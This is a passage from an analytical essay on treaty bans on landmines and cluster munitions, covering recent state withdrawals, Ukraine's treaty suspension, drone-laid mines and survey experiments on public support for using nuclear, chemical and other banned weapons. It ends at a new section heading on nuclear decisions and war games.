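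The Red Cross has long taken the opposite view. In 1996 it published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study by a retired British engineer officer of 26 conflicts since 1940. The study found no case in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding a war, and it concluded that their limited usefulness did not justify the harm to civilians. It also noted that minefields are expensive to lay and maintain properly, and can hinder the army that laid them. Erik Tollefsen and Pete Evans of the Red Cross revisited the question in November 2025 in response to the new claims of military need. ICDS itself cites their warning that mines with self-destruct devices still endanger civilians.

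Hardly any single weapon decides a war, so anti-personnel mines could fail the Red Cross's 1996 test and still be worth having on a particular stretch of border. The defenders' test is too easy, because it attributes the effect of the whole fortification to anti-personnel mines. A better test would compare similar stretches of front with and without these mines, where the defenders had the same artillery, drones and anti-vehicle mines. No army has published such a comparison. Until one does, the most reasonable estimate is that anti-personnel mines give a defender short of troops a modest advantage.

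The size of that advantage matters less to the Finnish and Baltic governments than it might to others, because they fear losing their countries. But they would lay the mines on their own land, where farmers and foresters would be at risk from any that deminers missed.

### Ukraine's mines and its "suspension"

Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty in the 2000s and appears to have used anti-personnel mines while a member. Human Rights Watch found that rockets had scattered mines around the Russian-occupied city of Izium in 2022, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Ukrainian forces had probably fired them. Ukraine promised to investigate and was still doing so in 2025.

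Later evidence comes largely from Ukrainian units, which posted videos of drones dropping mines in 2024 and 2025. Workshops also began making improvised mines in those years. The United States announced deliveries of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024, although the treaty forbids members to acquire them. Ukraine also had about 3.4 million Soviet-era mines, which it should have destroyed by 2010. A Ukrainian demining official told *Le Monde* in April 2025 that "moral considerations have no place when defending oneself". The International Campaign to Ban Landmines says the scale of Ukrainian use is unclear.

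When Ukraine suspended the treaty in July 2025, it argued that it had joined on the assumption that Russia, Britain and the United States would keep their promise in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum not to use force against it. Russia's invasion, it said, destroyed that assumption. Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the main agreement on how treaties work, which lets a state suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances" that it did not foresee.

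Several features of the mine treaty count against this argument:

- Members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", which covers wars of self-defence.
- The treaty forbids reservations, so a state cannot join while exempting itself from part of the ban.
- The rule against withdrawing during a war would be pointless if a member at war could escape its duties by suspending them.

Governments also wrote the treaty with war in mind. Even if Ukraine did not expect an invasion on this scale, the invasion does not change what it promised not to do. ICDS, which is somewhat more sympathetic than the campaigners, thinks general international law might allow a state to suspend a treaty that has no suspension clause, but it finds Ukraine's case hard to sustain. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to get out of a treaty with Slovakia on similar grounds and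 said such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines adds that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the argument during armed conflict. This point is weaker than its others because Article 73 provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves the matter open.

The other members rejected the suspension in December 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend. They could do little else. ICDS suggests that they might bring a legal case, but they would first have to show that the treaty lets every member sue over a breach that did not injure it directly. They also had little wish to punish a country under invasion. Under the simple decision rule, Ukraine's expected penalty for breaking the norm was small, while the military pressure to use mines was enormous. The ban on withdrawal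 during war kept Ukraine formally a member but did not stop it from laying mines.

### The American directive of December 2025

The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 after other governments refused to let it keep anti-personnel mines in Korea and the self-destructing ones that protect its anti-tank minefields. Its later limits on mines came from presidential policy. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula and promised not to export them, but it made an exception for Ukraine in 2024.

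On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the 2022 policy. According to the Arms Control Association, drawing on reporting by the *Washington Post*, his directive removes the geographical limit and lets senior regional commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or disable themselves after a set time. The treaty bans these like any other victim-activated mine.

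One memo could undo this restraint because the United States had made no treaty commitment. The five European governments had to pass laws, explain their withdrawal to every other treaty member and wait six months. This gave critics time to object, though they didn't change any government's mind. The directive came too late to have caused the European decisions, but the earlier American deliveries to Ukraine could have influenced them. Those deliveries had already shown NATO's eastern members that their most powerful ally considered these mines useful and was prepared to defend supplying them.

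### Self-destructing mines

Supporters of an exemption for non-persistent mines have a serious argument, because most of the outrage over mines concerns those that injure children decades after a war. Mines that stop working within days or weeks would avoid most of that danger while still slowing an attacker.

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, an older and weaker agreement from 1996, already uses this distinction. It requires scattered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days, though up to one in ten may fail to do so. A back-up must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the five departing states are all parties to the protocol, so they are all still bound by some rules on mines.

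If an army scattered a million mines that just met those limits, up to 100,000 would still be lying unexploded after a month, and up to 1,000 would still work after four months. That is far better than a million live mines, which counts in favour of the exemption. But farmers can't tell a dead mine from a live one by looking, so they would have to stay off the land until deminers had checked it. Mines can also fall short of the limits in snow or mud, or after storage.

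Even a self-destruct device that works perfectly doesn't protect anyone who steps on the mine before the time runs out. Around Izium, Human Rights Watch identified remains of rockets that carry a Soviet-designed mine with such a device, and the mines' victims there were civilians. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross, called the idea of safe mines a fallacy when she criticised the withdrawals.

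A ban with an exemption would also be harder to police than a total ban. Under a total ban, anyone who finds anti-personnel mines in a member state's depot knows that the state is breaking the treaty. If members could keep one type of mine, inspectors would have to open and test the mines, and the treaty has no inspectors. Campaigners therefore have a practical reason as well as a moral one for refusing to compromise. New designs will revive the argument, especially mines that use networks or AI to tell soldiers from civilians.

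### Drone-laid mines

Drones have changed how armies use mines more than self-destruct devices have. At the launch of *Landmine Monitor 2025*, one of the report's researchers said that Russian forces had shown drones delivering at least four types of anti-personnel mine and two types of anti-vehicle mine since late 2023 (UN Geneva, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025). Ukrainian units also use drones to deliver mines.

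Armies could already scatter mines with rockets, artillery and helicopters. A small drone lets a few soldiers do it, and they can mine a particular path or supply road far behind the enemy's trenches. Drones can also destroy vehicles that mines have disabled. In September 2024 a social media account that follows the war reported that a Russian drone had dropped mines on a Ukrainian road at dusk, that a truck had lost its tyres on them that night, and that drones had destroyed the truck the next day.

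The same method makes it easy to terrorise civilians. Human Rights Watch verified footage of Russian drones dropping anti-personnel mines in residential parts of Kherson. The mines injured several people, and one resident said some came in plastic bags, possibly to disguise them.

Drone-laid mines also weaken the safeguards that made older minefields less dangerous. Engineers who lay a minefield by hand can map and fence it, but a drone crew that drops a few mines each night on a contested road may keep no record, and shifting front lines can leave those mines among returning villagers. Russia refused the total ban but accepted Amended Protocol II, under which mines dropped from aircraft count as remotely delivered. Both Russia and Ukraine should therefore record where their drones drop mines and use only types that destroy themselves. Homemade mines are unlikely to do this reliably, so dropping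 them can break the protocol, as can failing to keep records.

Mines dropped by drones are also hard to attribute. Both armies inherited Soviet mines, so someone who finds one in a field can rarely tell which side dropped it. The campaign's researchers relied on videos that soldiers published, and they could not verify the location of most Ukrainian examples.

Yet drones can also replace mines. An operator can land an explosive drone beside a road, watch through its camera and attack when an enemy vehicle appears. The mine treaty permits this because a person decides when to fire. It gives a defender some of the benefits of a minefield and leaves fewer live mines behind, but the operator must stay awake and needs batteries and a signal. Which of the two effects is stronger will depend on whether armies can keep enough operators watching, and Finland and Poland are evidently not relying on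 that.

### Cluster munitions and the failure-rate argument

A cluster munition scatters bomblets, or submunitions, some of which fail to explode on landing and lie on the ground like mines. The 2008 convention followed Israel's heavy use of these weapons in southern Lebanon in 2006, where unexploded bomblets made farmland and villages dangerous.

During the negotiations some governments wanted to ban only cluster munitions with a high failure rate. The M85, a bomblet Israel had used in Lebanon, had a self-destruct device and failed only about 1 per cent of the time in tests. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, a 2007 report by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern for Norwegian People's Aid, examined strike sites in Lebanon and found that about 10 per cent had failed there. The report did much to discredit the idea of a percentage limit. Tests usually take place on firm, open ground with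 weapons in good condition, unlike use in war.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bases its exclusions on a weapon's design. It does not cover munitions that release only smoke, flares or decoys. It also excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. Some European anti-tank shells qualify because they release two large submunitions that search for a vehicle. This exclusion helped armies accept the ban because it left them a lawful weapon for destroying armoured vehicles, one of the main uses of cluster munitions, but it left no equivalent for attacking infantry spread over a wide area.

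#### American shells for Ukraine

The failure-rate argument returned in July 2023, when the United States agreed to send cluster shells to Ukraine. President Biden called the decision very difficult and said Ukraine was running out of ammunition. The pressure to send these decades-old weapons came from a shortage of lawful shells, not from any improvement in the weapons.

American law barred the export of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. Biden waived the restriction, and the Pentagon said it would send no shells with a rate above 2.35 per cent. Officials contrasted this with Russian cluster munitions, which they said failed 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The Congressional Research Service notes that clearance specialists often report rates of 10 to 30 per cent in the field, while manufacturers claim 2 to 5 per cent.

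Small percentages mean little without the number fired. Suppose that an army fires 1,000 shells containing 80 bomblets each.

| Failure rate | Unexploded bomblets from 80,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 800 |
| 2.35 per cent | 1,880 |
| 10 per cent | 8,000 |

Reliability alone doesn't answer the humanitarian objection, because an army that fires 10,000 such shells at the Pentagon's rate leaves more unexploded bomblets than one that fires 1,000 at the 10 per cent rate. Ukraine replied that it would be firing on its own territory, which Russia had already contaminated, and that it would record the locations and clear them afterwards. That is a better argument than the low failure rate, because the country taking the risk would also bear it, though individual farmers had no say.

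Britain, Canada and Spain distanced themselves from the decision without penalising the United States or Ukraine. American deliveries continued in 2024.

#### Lithuania's withdrawal and the record in 2026

Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the convention in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government cited the threat from Russia, which uses cluster munitions freely, and the need to keep every effective means of defence. Twelve days after the withdrawal, the four defence ministers issued their statement on mines. They had seen from Lithuania's case that a NATO member could leave a humanitarian disarmament treaty without losing its allies' support.

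That March, Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk also told parliament that Poland was considering leaving the cluster munitions convention, as Liang reports, although Poland had never joined it. His remark suggests that the details of the treaty mattered little in a debate about being tough on Russia.

The wider norm is under pressure from use as well as withdrawal. The 2026 edition of *Cluster Munition Monitor* counted 1,063 casualties, although it confirmed no use by any state party. Russia's heavy use continued into 2026, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026). Iran fired missiles with cluster warheads at Israel in June 2025 and used cluster munitions again in 2026. Iran probably chose them because few of its missiles get past Israeli defences, and a warhead that scatters bomblets can strike many places at once, though it can't be aimed at any of them.

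Mine Action Review also describes drones dropping submunitions in Ukraine as a growing threat. The convention covers munitions that release several bomblets, and bomblets designed for dispensers on aircraft. A single bomblet taken from an old shell and dropped by a drone is closer to a small bomb. It does not scatter explosives over a wide area, but it may still fail to explode and remain on the ground. Governments have not yet settled how the convention applies to such a weapon.

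### What Russia caused and what technology caused

Five of the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia or Belarus have withdrawn from the mine treaty, and no other state has. Drones and self-destruct devices are available to armies all over the world, so if better technology were the main cause, withdrawals should also have come from regions far from Russia. This pattern is the strongest reason to attribute the withdrawals to the Russian threat, together with doubts about American protection.

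Norway, the sixth neighbour, has remained in both treaties and joined the governments that criticised the withdrawals. It faces the same adversary with the same technology, so the threat alone does not force a government to leave. However, Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Norway also helped lead the campaigns for both bans and hosted the final negotiations on the mine treaty, so leaving would damage its leaders' reputation more at home and abroad. Geography and reputation both favour staying, and one case can't separate their effects.

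Technology had more influence on how armies use mines. Cheap drones let small units in Ukraine mine roads behind the front. They may also explain part of the demand for mines, since they have forced soldiers to leave their vehicles and move on foot. But armies in Myanmar and armed groups in Africa's Sahel region lay large numbers of mines by much simpler means. Improvised mines caused 2,077 of the casualties recorded worldwide in 2024, more than any other kind.

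| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| States that have left | 5 | 1 |
| Recent use by member governments | Ukraine; Thailand accuses Cambodia, which denies it | None confirmed |
| Recent use by other governments | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Main effect of new technology | Drones that lay mines | Drones that drop single bomblets |

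Treaty members use these weapons less than non-members, partly because governments that expect to need a weapon are less likely to join a ban on it. Thailand belongs to the mine treaty but not to the cluster munitions convention. During its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia, it used cluster munitions and complained to the UN that Cambodia had laid banned mines. The mine treaty may have restrained Thailand, or Thailand may have joined only the treaty banning the weapon it needed less.

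Armed groups also laid mines in ten member states in 2024 and 2025, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. The treaty requires those governments to outlaw mine-laying, but groups already fighting the state have little reason to obey.

Ukraine has been the hardest test of the mine treaty so far. It was a member when a much larger neighbour invaded, and it laid mines. No member of the cluster munitions convention has faced an invasion on that scale since joining, so its members' record of not using cluster munitions is less reassuring than it seems.

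## Survey experiments on nuclear, chemical and other banned weapons

Survey experiments can isolate how a weapon's usefulness affects people's willingness to use it better than the history of wars can, because wars differ in too many other ways. Researchers describe a possible attack, change one detail for some respondents, and compare the answers. Since 2013 they have varied how well nuclear weapons work, how many civilians die, which country attacks and which weapon it uses. The results differ on how strongly the public rejects banned weapons, and much of the difference comes from the scenarios the researchers wrote.

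### Nuclear strikes that work better

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) told Americans that al-Qaeda had an atomic bomb laboratory in Syria. Some respondents had to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on it. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version a person received. The nuclear strike's military advantage therefore grew only because the conventional strike became less effective.

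| Conventional strike's chance of success | Respondents who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | about 19 per cent |
| 70 per cent | about 39 per cent |
| 45 per cent | about 51 per cent |

Four in five respondents avoided the nuclear weapon when it offered no advantage, but a bare majority chose it when it was twice as likely to work as the conventional one. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military utility. Most opponents seemed to fear setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That concern reflects a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo, which would rule out nuclear weapons regardless of the consequences.

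Unlike the strike in Syria, which killed civilians by accident, the nuclear strike in Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) would kill them on purpose. The survey gave Americans a mock news article in which Iran broke a nuclear agreement, came under American sanctions and attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people. That is the Pearl Harbor death toll, as The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons* points out. The United States then invaded. Respondents could continue the ground war and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey in July 2015, and Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* gives the sample as 620 Americans.

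About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent still did when it would kill 2 million. More were ready to accept the decision if the government made it. Stanford News (2017) reports that 60 per cent would approve of killing the 2 million. Scott Sagan concluded that public support for the rule against attacking civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". The result also fits Dolan's idea that a duty to one's own soldiers can cancel a taboo, though the survey measured approval, not whether respondents found the choice tragic.

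The pattern holds outside the United States. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In each country, a majority or near majority would support a nuclear strike that worked better than the conventional options. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use and the British the least, with Americans and the French roughly level in between. Support fell as accidental civilian deaths rose, and the study found that flat prohibitions had little effect on opinion. All four countries have nuclear weapons, though Israel doesn't admit it, so the study doesn't show what people think in countries that have renounced them.

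### When a foreign state strikes

Foreign condemnation is part of the normative penalty for using a banned weapon. American officials long assumed that a nuclear strike would horrify their allies, and Schwartz tested this in 2021 by changing the attacking country. Three of the four experiments used American respondents and one used Indian respondents, with roughly 650 to 900 people in each. The stories closely followed the two earlier ones, with the Islamic State in place of al-Qaeda.

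| Story and respondents | Attacker | Approved of the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist laboratory, Americans | United States | 53.8 per cent |
| | France | 54.3 per cent |
| | Pakistan | 43.6 per cent |
| | Russia | 39.7 per cent |
| City in Iran, Americans | United States | 53.7 per cent |
| | Israel | 48.9 per cent |
| Terrorist laboratory, Indians | India | 55.7 per cent |
| | United States | 54.5 per cent |

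Across the experiments, between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents approved of a strike by a foreign state. Americans judged French and Israeli strikes about the same as American ones, with differences small enough to be due to chance. They were less approving of strikes by Russia and Pakistan, but about two in five still approved. Schwartz acknowledges in the article having registered the opposite prediction about allies before collecting the data, expecting people to judge them more strictly than their own government. The finding is therefore more trustworthy than Schwartz's later explanation that people treat allies as part of their own group and see violence in the group's defence as virtuous.

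The fourth experiment added a conventional strike on the laboratory. When the United States was the attacker, 72.8 per cent approved of the conventional strike and 62.9 per cent of the nuclear one. For Russia, the figures work out at about 49 and 47 per cent. Using a nuclear weapon lowered approval by ten points for the United States and about two for Russia, although the difference between those drops could be chance. If it is real, a disliked government loses little extra approval by using the forbidden weapon, because most of the disapproval is for the government. Russia's use of tear gas looks similar, as it added little to the sanctions Russia already faced.

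Schwartz also distinguished approving of a strike from preferring one. In the Iran scenario, 53.7 per cent would approve of an American nuclear attack, but only 40.1 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war. When the alternative was to bring the troops home without a victory, about a third preferred the nuclear attack and about 43 per cent thought it ethical. Approval is the better guide to what the public would let a leader do, and preference to what it would ask for. Judged by preference, the public appears considerably less eager to use nuclear weapons.

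### Six weapons compared

Those experiments mostly compared nuclear weapons with ordinary bombs. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) compared six kinds of weapon: cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults through Prolific, an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. In their scenario, Japan is in conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the United States is considering a strike on a factory that makes weapons for the enemy's warships.

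Each proposed strike had four features, and a computer drew each one at random:

- The target was Chinese or Russian.
- The weapon was one of the six.
- The chance of destroying the factory was 95 or 65 per cent.
- The attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

That makes 72 possible strikes. Each respondent saw ten pairs, rated each strike from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve), and said which strike in each pair they would choose. This produced 20,920 ratings.

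Researchers call this a conjoint design. In real wars, nuclear attacks kill more people than conventional ones, so an opinion poll about real attacks couldn't show whether people objected to the weapon or to the deaths. Here each feature of a strike was drawn separately, so a nuclear strike was as likely as a conventional one to kill only "some" people, to have a 95 per cent chance of success and to hit a Russian factory. Over thousands of strikes, the nuclear and conventional groups therefore had nearly the same mix of everything else. If the nuclear strikes still scored lower on average, the weapon itself must be the reason. Researchers can also use the same answers to estimate the effects of casualties and of the chance of success.

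| Change to the strike | Effect on the 1-to-5 rating |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster munition instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95 per cent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
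| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Respondents rated cyber weapons the most acceptable, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The difference between cyber and conventional weapons could be due to chance, as could the effect of the target's nationality. Chemical and biological weapons received almost the same rating. The only large drop in acceptance was between cluster munitions and chemical weapons, and support for legal bans divided at the same point. More than two-thirds of respondents strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but fewer than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions. These results suggest that Americans don't consider cluster munitions forbidden at all, which may help explain why protests against sending them to Ukraine had so little effect.

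Allison and colleagues call casualties the main determinant of support, and respondents agreed, with 71.4 per cent rating casualties very important and 57.6 per cent calling the weapon type very influential. But replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered respondents' scores by more than going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount". People may be more sensitive to a weapon's name than they realise, although casualties might have counted for more if the survey had given exact numbers of dead.

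#### A weaker strike that wins

A conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65 per cent chance of success and "some" deaths has an average rating of 2.84. A nuclear strike that also kills "some" people, but has a 95 per cent chance of success, comes to

2.84 − 0.91 + 0.18 = 2.11

The conventional strike scores 0.73 higher than the nuclear strike even though it is much more likely to fail. With "a massive amount of" deaths, it still scores 2.84 − 0.57 = 2.27, more than the nuclear strike that kills only "some". This calculation treats each feature's effect as independent of the others. If the effect of casualties can differ between weapons, the scores are 2.18 for the conventional strike and 1.96 for the nuclear one, so the order doesn't change.

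When respondents had to choose directly between a nuclear strike with high odds of success and a non-nuclear one with moderate odds, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear one. In the 2013 experiment, only 61 per cent chose the conventional strike, even though the nuclear strike's advantage was smaller (90 per cent odds against 70). Allison and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Their respondents had more alternatives and saw some strikes in which the nuclear weapon was less effective. They were also asked about attacking Russia or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the target in 2013 was al-Qaeda, which could not.

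#### What the design doesn't hold constant

The experiment controls what respondents read about deaths, but they may imagine worse consequences. Someone who reads that a nuclear bomb will kill "some" people may not believe it, or may think of fallout and burns that the story leaves out. Raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered ratings of a conventional strike by 0.72 points but of a nuclear strike by only 0.30, perhaps because respondents had assumed many deaths from the start, though the nuclear ratings were also already near the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall. Part of the penalty for the word "nuclear" may therefore come from the consequences respondents expect.

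Fear of retaliation is harder to dismiss than Allison and colleagues suggest. In their survey, 87.1 per cent of respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike, and 87.6 per cent expected one after a chemical strike. Respondents thought cluster munitions were the most likely to escalate the war, but disliked them much less than chemical weapons. Allison and colleagues conclude from this that retaliation matters less than norms. But they asked only how likely a counterattack was, not how severe it would be. The expected harm from retaliation depends on both, and a nuclear counterattack would be far worse than a conventional one.

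### Chemical against nuclear weapons

Allison and colleagues note that their ranking contradicts that of Michal Smetana and colleagues, who found in 2021 that people object more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. In that survey, 2,350 Americans and Britons read about a hypothetical war with North Korea. Allied air strikes had already destroyed North Korea's ability to use nuclear or chemical weapons, but the invasion was slow and costly, so the allied commander proposed a bombing campaign to force a surrender. One group read that the bombs would be conventional, another nuclear and a third chemical. Among the 2,138 people who passed the attention checks, 43 per cent approved of the conventional campaign, 21 per cent of the nuclear one and 14 per cent of the chemical one.

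Respondents expected the nuclear strike to kill more people than the gas attack, and approval barely changed whether the story predicted 25,000 civilian deaths or 160,000. In a follow-up survey of 596 people, most considered the two weapons equally immoral, but their associations with the weapons differed. Sixty per cent associated nuclear weapons more with modern, powerful countries, while only 6 per cent said this of chemical weapons, which respondents tended to link with terrorists and "rogue states". This is close to Price's account of how gas came to be seen as a weapon of the weak, and it fits the idea that citizens of a great power can dislike gas partly because they see it as beneath their country's status.

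The two studies may disagree because their scenarios involved different enemies. North Korea could not hit back in Smetana's scenario, so respondents had little reason to reject the nuclear option for fear of nuclear retaliation, whereas they had good reason to in the Pacific scenario. Respondents in the 2023 survey also read a short description of all six weapons and rated twenty strikes, and seeing gas next to a nuclear bomb may have reminded them how much more destructive the bomb is. Nobody has yet run both versions on the same people, so these explanations remain guesses. Both studies found that people consider chemical and nuclear weapons far less acceptable than conventional force.

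Schwartz, summarising earlier work with Christopher Blair and Jonathan Chu, reports that some people hide their support for chemical weapons even in anonymous online surveys. The three found no such concealment for nuclear weapons. Private support for chemical weapons is therefore probably somewhat higher than the published percentages. This weakens the case that the taboo is deeply felt, but it supports the idea that a norm exists, since people hide a view only when they expect others to condemn it.

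### Reminders, realism and the missing options

Critics of the Iran experiment object that nobody in its scenario speaks up for the law. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment in a 2020 study, adding reminders about legal and ethical rules. In *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (2019), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, one of the two writes that these reminders reversed the result for saturation bombing (the mass bombing of a city). According to the post, generals and human rights groups would invoke the Geneva Conventions in a real crisis, so real support would be much lower than a controlled survey suggests.

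Koch and Wells (2021) gave Americans vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) reports that this also reduced support for an attack, on both moral and self-interested grounds. An explicit risk of nuclear retaliation reduced support too, but the same study found more support when the attack was the president's decision, so the influences on public opinion in a real crisis wouldn't all push in the same direction. Partisanship can also affect support. Allison and colleagues cite a poll in which a plurality of Democrats eventually backed Biden's decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine and a majority of Republicans opposed it, a split that is hard to explain by attitudes toward the weapons themselves.

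*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (Sagan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the debate. Sagan and Valentino found the public's readiness to break ethical and legal rules "deeply troubling" and proposed research into ways to reduce it. They have a point that norms can be measured only by seeing "how much they constrain behavior when other values are at stake", so a scenario in which the forbidden weapon brings no benefit would not test the norm. Schwartz adds the example of torture, which Americans found easy to condemn before the attacks of September 2001 and harder afterwards.

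Carpenter and Montgomery were right, though, that the choice between a nuclear attack and a bloody ground war was too narrow. Governments can also negotiate or give up. The best evidence for this is that only a third of respondents wanted a nuclear attack when Schwartz added withdrawal as an option. People in an online survey also risk nothing and have only a few minutes to decide. It isn't obvious which way this biases the answers, since people at war may be angrier as well as more careful. The Russian evidence is useful here because it covers a real change in the threat. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* summarises work by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, who found that Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, despite the Kremlin's nuclear threats.

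### Does the public hold a nuclear taboo?

Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, argues that the public has no true nuclear taboo, comparable to the ones on incest and cannibalism, because half of it supports a nuclear strike in these surveys. But Schwartz concedes that the survey scenarios stress the benefits of nuclear use, that none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and that many respondents opposed the strikes anyway. On this view, part of the public holds a norm against nuclear use that is weaker than a taboo.

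Surveys test one half of Tannenwald's definition better than the other. They have shown that the public's rule against using nuclear weapons has exceptions, but they can't show whether people would think of a nuclear strike unprompted, because the questionnaire describes one and lists its advantages. Ordinary people could go decades without considering a nuclear strike, and 50 per cent could still support one within a week of a president proposing it. A taboo in the strict sense can collapse suddenly in this way, and the experiments fit that pattern better than they fit slow erosion.

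People who support nuclear use may have moral reasons for doing so. In Schwartz's first experiment, 89 per cent of those who thought the strike ethical approved of it, compared with 17 per cent of those who thought it unethical. Many who approved evidently believed that protecting their own side was the moral course. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that this research has brought new methods more than new theory, with many studies using surveys to compare fear of retaliation with moral restraint as reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz's figures suggest that morality can also be a reason to use them, which such a comparison will miss.

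Tannenwald has replied that the taboo is "increasingly an elite phenomenon". If so, opinion polls are looking for it in the wrong people.

### Officials and legislators

The public doesn't order strikes, so its survey answers matter only if leaders heed public opinion or share it. There is decent evidence that they heed it. Schwartz cites an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it, partly because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. Allison and colleagues list three more studies. In one, showing British politicians opinion data changed their views on foreign policy. In another, military officers were warier of recommending force when the public opposed it. The most directly relevant, a 2025 study by Smetana and colleagues, found that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support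 nuclear use.

It is less certain whether leaders think like the public. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each with one result from ordinary citizens and one from members of an elite. In over 98 per cent of the pairs, changing the story moved both groups in the same direction. Schwartz also found that respondents who resembled officials in education, income, age and sex reacted much like everyone else.

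Kertzer's result does not show that citizens and officials support using banned weapons at similar levels, because two groups can move in the same direction from very different starting points. If a more effective weapon raised support from 19 to 51 per cent among citizens and from 1 to 3 per cent among ministers, support would rise in both groups, but only the first change would be worrying. Few experiments have asked officials about nuclear weapons directly, and Schwartz calls for more. The studies of legislators and officers also concern democracies, where leaders face voters, as Bashar al-Assad did not have to. The survey experiments on chemical weapons did not measure Syrian opinion.

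### When the banned weapon improves

The 2026 study measured the effect of better odds separately for each weapon, which allows a rough estimate of how much improving one of them matters. In the table, both weapons start with a 65 per cent chance of success, and then only the disfavoured one rises to 95 per cent. Figures are rounded.

| Weapon | Rating against a conventional strike, equal odds | Gain from 95 per cent odds | Rating against the conventional strike, still at 65 per cent |
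|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | −0.19 | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Chemical | −0.68 | +0.17 | −0.51 |
| Biological | −0.66 | +0.09 | −0.57 |
| Nuclear | −0.84 | +0.15 | −0.70 |

Better performance eliminates the disadvantage of cluster munitions, but only about a quarter of the disadvantage of chemical weapons, a sixth for nuclear weapons and an eighth for biological weapons. A conventional weapon gains 0.27 from the same improvement, more than a biological or nuclear weapon does. A moderate rise in utility is therefore enough to overcome a weak norm among the American public, but not a strong one.

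This estimate may not hold for every kind of improvement. The benefit in that study was a better chance of destroying a factory. The large shifts towards nuclear use came when the enemy couldn't respond in kind and either the conventional option was failing badly against terrorists with a bomb or 20,000 American lives were at stake. A new weapon that offered a similar benefit against a similar enemy might get more public tolerance than the table implies, but Smetana's North Korea scenario gives reason not to count on it. In that scenario, gas promised to end a costly invasion without sending in more troops, much as Marshall had hoped to save soldiers in 1945, and the enemy couldn't respond in kind, yet only 14 per cent approved. The scenario didn't vary how well the gas would work or how many soldiers it would save, so it can't show whether a bigger benefit would have raised approval.

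Support for using a banned weapon falls sharply when the lawful alternative improves. In the 2013 experiment, raising the conventional strike's chance of success from 45 to 90 per cent cut the share who preferred the nuclear strike from 51 to 19 per cent. A government could therefore help sustain public opposition to a banned weapon by buying effective conventional ones.

Respondents also seem to judge weapons largely by category, so a change of label could matter as much as a change in performance. Allison and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the public sees tear gas in Ukraine quite differently from nerve agents, although the Chemical Weapons Convention bans both in war. If they are right, a new agent that people associated with policing or medicine would escape much of the 0.73-point penalty that the label "chemical" carries, even if it worked no better than older agents.

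## Nuclear decisions and war games

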